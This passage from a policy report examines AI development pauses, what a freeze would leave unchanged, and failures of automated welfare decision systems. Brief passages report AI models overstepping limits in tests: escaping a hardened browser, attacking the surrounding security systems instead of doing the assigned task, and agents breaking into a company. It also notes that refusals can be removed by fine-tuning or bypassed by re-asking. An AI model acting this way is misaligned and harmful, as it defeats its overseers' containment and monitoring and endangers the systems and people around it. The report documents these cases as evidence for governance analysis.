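The strongest example of outside intervention came before any of these pauses, on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), presumably because it could not separate foreign users from American ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

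The order relied on export controls, which let the government require a licence before a company shares sensitive technology with foreigners. The department withdrew the licence requirement in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The episode shows that an American official can take a frontier model out of use within hours and without a new law. But the order concerned access to two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic from training others. A future order might affect research more directly, because export rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company shares technology with a foreign national inside the United States. Such an order could bar a laboratory's foreign researchers from working on its models. This would be an indirect way to stop a training run, and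 a company could challenge it in court.

| What stopped | Who ordered it | How long | Binding? | What it reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | 18 days | Yes | Access to finished models |
| Certain frontier training at OpenAI | OpenAI | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | No | Research |
| External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments at Anthropic | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training environments | No | Research |
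| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | At most eleven days | No | Research |
| Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI released a successor on 17 November | No | Release |
| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks | No | Research |
| General release of new frontier models by Anthropic | Anthropic | Until it is better at flagging misuse | No | Release |

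The only binding stop applied to access to finished models, and every stop on research was voluntary. A company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, predicted in September that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) reported that by late November, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal or to stop training more advanced ones. Keeping models internal would protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic acknowledged that it would not eliminate the risks. It would also do little about the accelerating research that worries Barnett and Amodei.

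The White House has so far preferred pledges from companies to legal powers over them. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that broke the pledge would be embarrassed but would face no legal penalty.

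No American agency clearly has the power to order a binding stop to AI research today, and only Congress could create a clear federal power over training. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to restrict AI development, but it has no force unless Congress passes it. Amodei also asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He regards a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but he wants the law to require independent testing and a risk assessment before each new training run. The government could then block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

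Amodei also wants to limit how fast AI can build its own successors. Anthropic now bars a newly trained frontier model from working on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait gives people time to study each model and limits how quickly one generation can follow another. If every generation needed help from the one before, a 14-day wait would permit up to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's rule would therefore hardly slow development unless AI began producing new generations extremely fast.

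Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker that the plan depends entirely on the regulator. He complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the established laboratories to write the rules and shut out competitors. Both are good reasons to spread the power among several bodies and let courts review its use, but weaker reasons to keep the present arrangement, in which the same laboratories write their own rules and no regulator checks them.

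In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports the plan's mandatory assessments and audits but doubts that they will constrain companies, because a company that wanted to could write a reassuring report. He also thinks that the companies' wish to protect their secrets has weakened the promise of employee-like access. His criticism seems right about disclosure and testing on their own. It applies less to a power to block a training run, provided the regulator can refuse permission when the evidence is poor.

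### Brussels, the American states and Beijing

The European Commission has broader standing powers than any American agency. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

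These powers are binding, but they depend on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The Commission could therefore keep a model away from European customers while its developer trained the next one in California. The threat of losing those customers might still discourage a developer from training a model it expected the Commission to reject, but it would have less effect on a company that planned to keep the model for its own research.

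Several leading AI laboratories are in California, where the main law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The state can seek fines from developers that do not comply, but the law does not let officials halt a training run. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, which he takes as a sign that companies may submit one document for the law and follow another. States could pass stricter laws, unless Congress overrides them. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

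China's rules have a similar gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. The Chinese leadership could probably stop a laboratory anyway, given its influence over large companies, and might do so faster than any Western government. But it would do so only if it wanted to, and foreigners would find it hard to tell whether the laboratory had stopped.

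### Between governments

No international body can order a company or a state to stop training. The UN's scientific panel can assess the evidence and warn governments, which may ignore it. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue about the technology. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, a hotline might have given the Chinese government information and some time to respond, but it would not have given that government any authority over the laboratory where the incident began.

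Amodei supports the hotline and wants further cooperation with China, but he also wants to keep the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. The controls are defensible because a larger American lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down. But they may also make the regime of Scher and colleagues harder to negotiate, because China would have to admit inspectors from a country still trying to keep it behind.

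## What would keep changing if AI development stopped?

If a freeze on AI development began tomorrow and everyone obeyed it, people could still improve the software around existing models, adapt the models to particular jobs, run them for longer or more cheaply, build them into machines and bring them into more workplaces. A benefits office that barely used AI when the freeze began might be unable to work without it five years later.

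### One model, two scores

A better harness can raise what an AI system achieves without changing the model inside it. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how few actions they need compared with people who played the same games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gave two scores for Astra on the same day in September 2026, 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

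The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Similarly, a person would do better on an exam if they could remember their work on earlier questions than if they had only their notes, without being any cleverer.

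ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so the fairest comparison is between 62.7 and 98.6 percent, both at maximum effort. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the 36-point difference did not come from improving the model.

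Many news reports overlooked the difference in harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that journalists, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra. A freeze before Astra would have prevented that rise, but it would not have stopped anyone from improving the harness.

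OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its explanation. ChatGPT already used both settings, and it is hard to imagine a freeze that would forbid them.

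The 36-point gain may not carry over to all other work. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work in a ministry lacks. Some of the gain also came from letting the model remember its work, and a harness that already does this has less room for improvement. But models can now build parts of a harness themselves. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, the model made its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted where patrols would move. After a freeze, people could still use existing models to improve their harnesses.

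### Other ways to get more from a finished model

Letting a model think longer can also improve results. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. The cost of the whole test also fell from about $38,000 to $26,000, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. With the better harness, extra effort made almost no difference, since the scores were already close to 100 percent. We therefore can't simply add up the gains from each kind of improvement, because some improvements solve the same problem.

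Fine-tuning is a small amount of further training that adapts a model to a task, such as reading an office's old case files. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow up to 10^23 operations of fine-tuning on an existing model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about sixty times the allowance. The allowance is probably too little to make a much more capable general model, but enough to make an existing one considerably better at a narrow job. It is also enough to remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone who has the weights can often do with little work.

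Inference would probably keep getting cheaper too, though perhaps more slowly. On the puzzles that Astra solved with both harnesses, the better harness used 49 percent fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Engineers could also serve models with more efficient software. But much of the recent fall in prices came from new models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares two models of similar ability on security tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. A freeze would prevent savings of this kind. The draft agreement would also restrict research into better AI chips.

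Robotics could still advance, because engineers could go on connecting existing models to better arms, sensors and vehicles. A general model can interpret a robot's camera images and plan its actions, while simpler software moves its joints. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best score on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Reasoning about a photograph is much easier than tightening a screw, but a model with this ability could be useful in machines that nobody has built yet, even if the model itself never improved. Factories take time to build, so robotics would probably change more slowly than software.

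Companies could also turn a finished model into new products. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added "dots" to the model's safety documentation. Dots are always-on agents built on Astra and the company's existing agent capabilities. An office that had approved Astra for answering occasional questions might find its supplier now offering an assistant that worked through the night. The officials who approved the first product would have to decide whether to approve the new one, even though the model was the same.

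### How quickly would AI spread?

Adoption could matter more than any of these technical improvements, because most American businesses do not yet report using AI. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used it in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running copy of the results published by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 17.8 percent for mid-December 2025 and 22.4 percent for early August 2026.

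A rise of four points in eight months is half a point a month. If the share kept rising along a straight line, it would reach half of all firms after another

(50 − 22) / 0.5 = 56 months,

which is a little under five years.

The result depends heavily on which numbers are used. Without rounding, the same two surveys give four years. The series from mid-November 2025 to early October 2026, when the share reached 24.6 percent, gives about three years from then. Its last ten weeks alone give less than two, but ten weeks are too few to trust. The share can move by more than a point between surveys, as it did when it fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between late January and early February.

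A straight-line projection could easily underestimate how fast AI use would spread. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster, as suppliers improve their products and firms copy their competitors. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 percent of firms surveyed from December to May expected to use AI within six months. By the start of November, the share was 25 percent.

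But it could also be too fast, because the firms that find AI most useful tend to adopt it first, and the remaining firms may have less to gain. Use is highest in the information sector and in finance, and much lower in construction and restaurants. A freeze could itself slow adoption or speed it up. Some firms might lose interest if the models stopped improving. Others might stop waiting for the next model and rebuild their procedures around the current one, since it would no longer be out of date within a year. The second effect seems at least as likely, so a freeze on development could speed up dependence on existing systems.

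Counting firms also understates how many people AI reaches, because large employers use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a special Census survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. By October, about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using it, according to a chart by the software developer Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Half of the workforce could therefore have an employer that uses AI well before half of firms do.

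Other measures give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September, according to an index based on corporate spending from the financial technology company Ramp. Ramp sees only some firms' spending, and those firms may not be typical, so the index could overstate adoption. But it also misses free tools, which lowers its figure. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure of about 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. Some of these people may have worked for large firms, and others may have used AI without their employer knowing.

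Even the wording of a survey question can greatly change the answer. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of large firms said yes that September. It then asked about AI use in any business function, and by February the figure was around 30 percent. In October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to change the wording again, and it now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI". The share saying yes hardly moved after that change. Still, an institution that wanted to track its country's dependence on AI would do well to keep asking the same question.

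None of these figures measures how much a firm relies on AI. A shop that drafts advertisements with a chatbot and a bank that lets a model decide which payments to block both count as adopters. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of the firms that used AI used it in three functions or fewer. If AI development stopped with adoption at 25 percent, that figure could therefore stay almost unchanged for years while the firms already counted rapidly became more dependent on AI.

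### How much would a freeze give up?

Recent history suggests that even a short freeze could prevent large gains in capability. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 0.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. If a freeze had begun the next day, nobody would have had a model like Astra, which came less than five months later, and better software would probably not have made up the difference. The two settings that roughly tripled Sol's score would have raised GPT-5.5's only to about 1 percent if they had the same proportional effect. This is one test on which progress was unusually fast, so it is not a measure of progress in general.

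The economic loss is harder to estimate. It might be fairly small in the first year or two, because firms could still gain plenty from existing models. Three quarters of American firms do not report using them, and most adopters use them narrowly. The loss would grow as firms ran out of easy uses, and would be greatest in work that needs a more capable model, perhaps including medical research. The growth lost over ten years would depend mainly on how good the missing models would have been, which nobody knows.

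### Why the date matters

A freeze leaves the strongest existing models in place, so its effect depends on when it starts. Barnett's regime would permit inference on existing systems, which Barnett describes as "not catastrophically dangerous". OpenAI has since developed a model that makes it harder to assume this about existing systems.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its judgement partly on tests in which Astra broke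 out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. In a separate test, the model found and used two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The other safeguards would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

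The Critical label is a company's classification of its own model, and defenders also look for flaws in order to fix them, so the label does not prove that Astra is catastrophically dangerous in Barnett's sense. But if a model can attack well-protected critical systems on its own, it would be reckless to allow unrestricted inference on it merely because it was already finished. Someone who supported Barnett's regime in the spring could reasonably want a stricter one now that monitors inference as well as training.

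The safeguards on Astra work because OpenAI keeps the weights. It can monitor how people use the model, ban users, fix weaknesses and withdraw the model. AISI explains that a developer that publishes its weights permanently loses these options, because anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer. AISI's testers had little trouble with refusals from recent open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they asked again. Barnett adds that stolen weights would be about as hard to contain as published ones.

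Recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag closed ones suggest how soon they might catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by four months on average since January. Estimates of the lag in cyber capability are somewhat longer. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, while Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

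If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model could match Astra between January and April 2027. This is a rough projection. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the large jumps in cyber capability that closed models made in April 2026, let alone Astra's.

This is probably the best argument for an early freeze. The leading open-weight models for which Epoch AI gives an estimate took four to six times the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations to train, so their developers could not legally use runs of that size to catch up with Astra. A freeze in December 2026 would keep the strongest published models roughly where they are. If it began a year later, somebody might already have published a model as capable as Astra, and no later rule could undo that.

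Even an early freeze would leave some dangerous AI abilities publicly available. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, and the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with the model's weights could keep doing this during a freeze.

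Published weights also have an advantage for institutions. AISI notes that nobody can change or withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies. That makes a dangerous model impossible to recall, but it also means that a court with the staff to run its own copy of a model could keep working if a supplier raised its prices or ended the product.

### Would institutions use the time?

Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt. If half of firms needed another three to five years to start using AI, legislatures could write rules and offices could train staff before the technology was everywhere. The case for a freeze is much stronger if institutions would use this time well.

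Governments could use surveys of firms' plans to prepare for changes in AI use six months ahead, though not five years ahead. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14 percent. Their plans were more accurate by the end of 2025, when just over 20 percent expected to use AI, and just over 21 percent did so in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similarly close match in the first half of 2025.

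OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer is an encouraging example of what an organisation can do with extra time. Its staff used the pause to isolate the training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. The company later tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult task. Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and they do not show how much of this improvement came from the pause. The company also had the unusual advantages of knowing roughly what to fix, which it had learned from the Hugging Face incident, and employing the people who could fix it.

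Small businesses have been slower to prepare. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of former participants in the bank's training programme for small firms. The share using AI rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 86 percent in August 2026. Writing a policy on how employees should use AI is one of the easiest ways to prepare, but 74 percent of the owners who used it had no formal policy. A firm with four employees may not need one, and these businesses are not a national sample.

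The same survey gives a better reason for optimism. Only 18 percent of the businesses using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 84 percent reported no change in their workforce because of it. This suggests that most of these businesses still have people who know how to do the work without AI. They could write down their old procedures and practise them now with little effort. If they waited until those people had retired, they would have to rebuild the knowledge from scratch, even if the AI model they used had not changed.

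## How do automated systems already shape the decisions of public bodies?

Extra time helps an institution only if it still makes its own decisions. Many public bodies already leave some of theirs to automated systems, so one can object that a limit on future research comes too late for them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) supplies much of the reasoning for this objection. It argues that some AI systems have become centres of power in their own right because they screen job applicants, settle loan applications and coordinate supplies with very little human involvement. This claim is about what the systems do in society and does not require them to be conscious or to count as persons. Meanwhile, the law on delegating decisions, giving reasons and judicial review still assumes that a human official decides.

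The best evidence comes from welfare offices in Australia and the Netherlands. It is fairly old, since officials had stopped using all the systems in question before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But courts and inquiries have therefore had time to establish what happened.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The government piloted it in 2015 and introduced it fully in September 2016. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later investigated it. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview of how the scheme worked.

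Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but employers often told the tax office only what they had paid over a year. The software compared the employer's figure with the income the person had declared. If the two differed, the person got a letter telling them to go online and explain. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the earnings evenly over the whole period and recalculated the benefit.

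Suppose that a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Her employer reported A$13,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, this comes to A$500 each, so she seems to have hidden an income for the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a made-up rule, to keep the numbers simple), the software would calculate a debt of

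13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$2,600.

She actually owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty, which would be another A$260.

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared tax records with declared income for years. Before Robodebt, its officers treated a mismatch only as a reason to look at a file. They checked about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, and the claimant had to disprove the debt. Some people had to document earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404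 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, but the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Some appealed anyway, and several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the debts in those cases but kept using averaging for everybody else. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so in practice the tribunal could not stop the scheme by reversing individual decisions.

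The department and its partner, the Department of Social Services, had plenty of warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services doubt that averaging fits the law | The proposal to cabinet does not mention averaging and says that no new law is needed |
| December 2016 | The main welfare charities' council describes wrong debts and unfair penalties | Ministers defend the scheme |
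| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asks whether the scheme is legal | Officials give an untrue explanation, and the Ombudsman's report clears the calculations |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible | Nobody asks the firm to finish it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advise that averaging cannot prove the debt of a woman who has gone to court | The department recalculates her debt as zero, hoping to end the case |
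| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, says that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | The government settles a second case and abandons averaging as sole proof |

People in the two departments had the information they needed almost from the start, but some of them kept it from others. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it had investigated engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one had intentionally misled Social Services while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission referred neither for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal trial. It cleared Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the plan, finding that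 he was entitled to rely on his department's advice, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports. A minister can therefore have full authority over a scheme but lack the information to exercise that authority, even when all his advisers are human.

The Federal Court's ruling, or the prospect of it, ended the scheme. Shortly before the second case concluded in November 2019, the government announced that it would stop relying on averaged tax data alone. The court then declared that such data could not satisfy an official that a debt existed. The announcement came a little over three years after the full launch and about five years after the first legal warning.

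Repairing the damage has taken much longer. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled other people's unpaid debts. In June 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million, mostly as interest, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Claimants reopened that settlement after the royal commission uncovered documents their lawyers had never seen, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Services Australia expects payments for individually assessed claims to begin in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*, so someone who received a false debt in 2016 may wait twelve years for full compensation.

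TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The budget package that included the scheme was meant to save A$1.7 billion. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

### SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to select people for fraud investigations. Cities and national agencies could request a project in a particular neighbourhood. The system then combined records on work, taxes, debts, benefits, housing and much else, and a risk model compared them with patterns that its designers associated with fraud. When the model flagged someone, government inspectors reviewed the records and could file a risk report. SyRI did not itself cut anyone's benefits, but the projects screened thousands of residents who were not under suspicion, often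 in poor districts. The government kept the model secret. It also did not automatically tell people that it had reported them, which made the reports hard to contest.

Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, which had been in force for about six years, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque to check and saw a risk of discrimination. The government did not appeal. Unlike the Australian claimants, SyRI's challengers did not have to prove that the system had produced wrong answers, which they could not have done without seeing the model.

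The childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance, and from 2013 it used a risk model to score applications. The model learned from earlier cases, and its inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International, the system gave them no explanation for a high score.

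A parent who could not document a small part of the costs might then have to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros in total. Officials also treated whole groups as suspect, such as all the customers of one childcare agency. The model helped decide whom the tax administration investigated, but the harsh repayment rule ruined the families. An early estimate was about 26,000 affected parents, and later counts were higher.

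These parents had a human reviewer and a right to go to court, but for years neither helped them much. The highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rule until October 2019. The national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017, and a few members of parliament and journalists kept asking questions. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. The model had been in use for about seven years, and compensation took years more.

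In the SyRI case, a Dutch court struck down a law because nobody could check how the system worked, but in the childcare cases, Dutch judges mostly applied a harsh rule as officials had read it. An independent court therefore might not correct officials if its judges share their view of the law.

### How can an official lose control of a decision?

The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, written by a Senate committee, lists several ways to automate an administrative decision. Software can make the decision, make an interim assessment, recommend an outcome to an official, guide the official through the facts and the law, or do part of the fact-finding. Only the first removes the official altogether, but an official who signs every decision may still have little control over them.

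The simplest reason is volume. Suppose a proper review of a Robodebt file took one hour and an officer worked 40 hours a week. The old workload of 20,000 files a year would need about ten officers, while the new workload of 20,000 a week would need 500. If the department employed only 50, each could spend six minutes on a file, and the review would be close to a formality. Real reviews probably took much longer than an hour, which would make the shortage worse.

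Officials also have trouble catching a system's mistakes when it gives no reasons. A Dutch official who received a high score without an explanation could look for problems in the file, but could not tell whether the score was mistaken. Most files turn out to contain some irregularity if someone searches long enough, so finding one did not confirm the score. A system can also act before an official has a chance to intervene. Some Australians first heard of their debt from a debt collector, when it was too late for an official to prevent the mistake.

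Staff may also lose the skill they need to disagree with an automated system. Robodebt's online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries. People who learn a job from the software are poorly placed to notice its mistakes.

The evidence for automation bias, a more psychological explanation, is weaker than one might expect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made a decision about school teachers after receiving advice that conflicted with other information. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in the first experiment (605 people), the second (904 people) or the third (1,345 civil servants).

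The second experiment found that people were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare scandal, then in the news, had made these civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist bad advice, although nobody knows how long they would keep doing so.

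These experiments compare algorithms with experts, so they do not show that officials are good at rejecting bad advice from either. The participants also had no backlog of cases and no manager counting how often they disagreed with the advice. When officials approve recommendations in real cases without scrutiny, the cause is therefore more likely to be workload and office rules, both of which an office can change, than special deference to computers.

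Language models may be harder to resist because they give reasons with their advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a small randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. One group received sound diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. The second group scored about 14 percentage points lower. The trial tested doctors on written cases rather than officials deciding claims, and it did not compare the model with a human adviser. Still, the doctors' training and professional knowledge did not fully protect them from fluent wrong answers.

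### Does a title give an AI system authority?

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella, which began as an assistant on the government's online portal, as a member of his cabinet. Rama put it in charge of overseeing all public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times (2025) reported. The cabinet title alone does not show that the government handed power to a machine.

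Albania's AI system Diella is called a minister, but the president's decree gave Prime Minister Rama direct responsibility for it. ProPakistani's *Albania Appoints First-Ever AI “Minister” to Fight Corruption* (2025) reports that legal experts thought further steps would be needed to settle the system's official status, and that a leading opposition politician called the appointment unconstitutional. A human minister can refuse to sign a contract, answer questions in parliament and resign, but Diella cannot take responsibility for anything, so the prime minister answers for its mistakes.

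The title would not remove the opportunity for corruption either. A bidder could still bribe the people who write the criteria for a tender, choose the data and maintain the system. A system that ranks bids might even make corruption harder to see if everybody assumed the ranking was neutral.

Diella could still gain real influence, whatever its constitutional status, if procurement staff always accepted its recommendations and losing bidders could not find out why they had lost. The Dutch risk model had no official title, but it probably affected more lives than most ministers do. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) also mentions that the Albanian government uses AI to translate legislation and align it with EU law. A mistranslated clause could bind every court in the country, and it would attract much less attention than a virtual minister.

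### Welfare, courts and armies since 2025

After the Robodebt disaster, an Australian royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, including a clear way to seek review, plain explanations and access to the algorithms for independent experts. It also recommended a body to audit such systems. In November 2023 the government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations in full or in principle, but it promised only to consider these two, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

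In April 2026, an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) still called for such a framework. Its example was a program that calculates how much support an elderly person will receive, and it argued that an accountable human should be able to override the result. An opinion piece is weak evidence about how that program works, but the example is worrying because an error in home care can do harm within days, long before a class action could begin.

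In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including made-up quotations. That October, they told a Senate committee chairman that their staff had used generative AI to draft the rulings, which were issued before the normal checks. Each ruling carried a judge's name, so a human had formally made the decision. The correction took only days because the rulings were public and gave reasons, and the losing side's lawyers had a strong incentive to check the quotations. People with an unexplained welfare debt also have a strong incentive to find errors, but they have no stated reasons to check.

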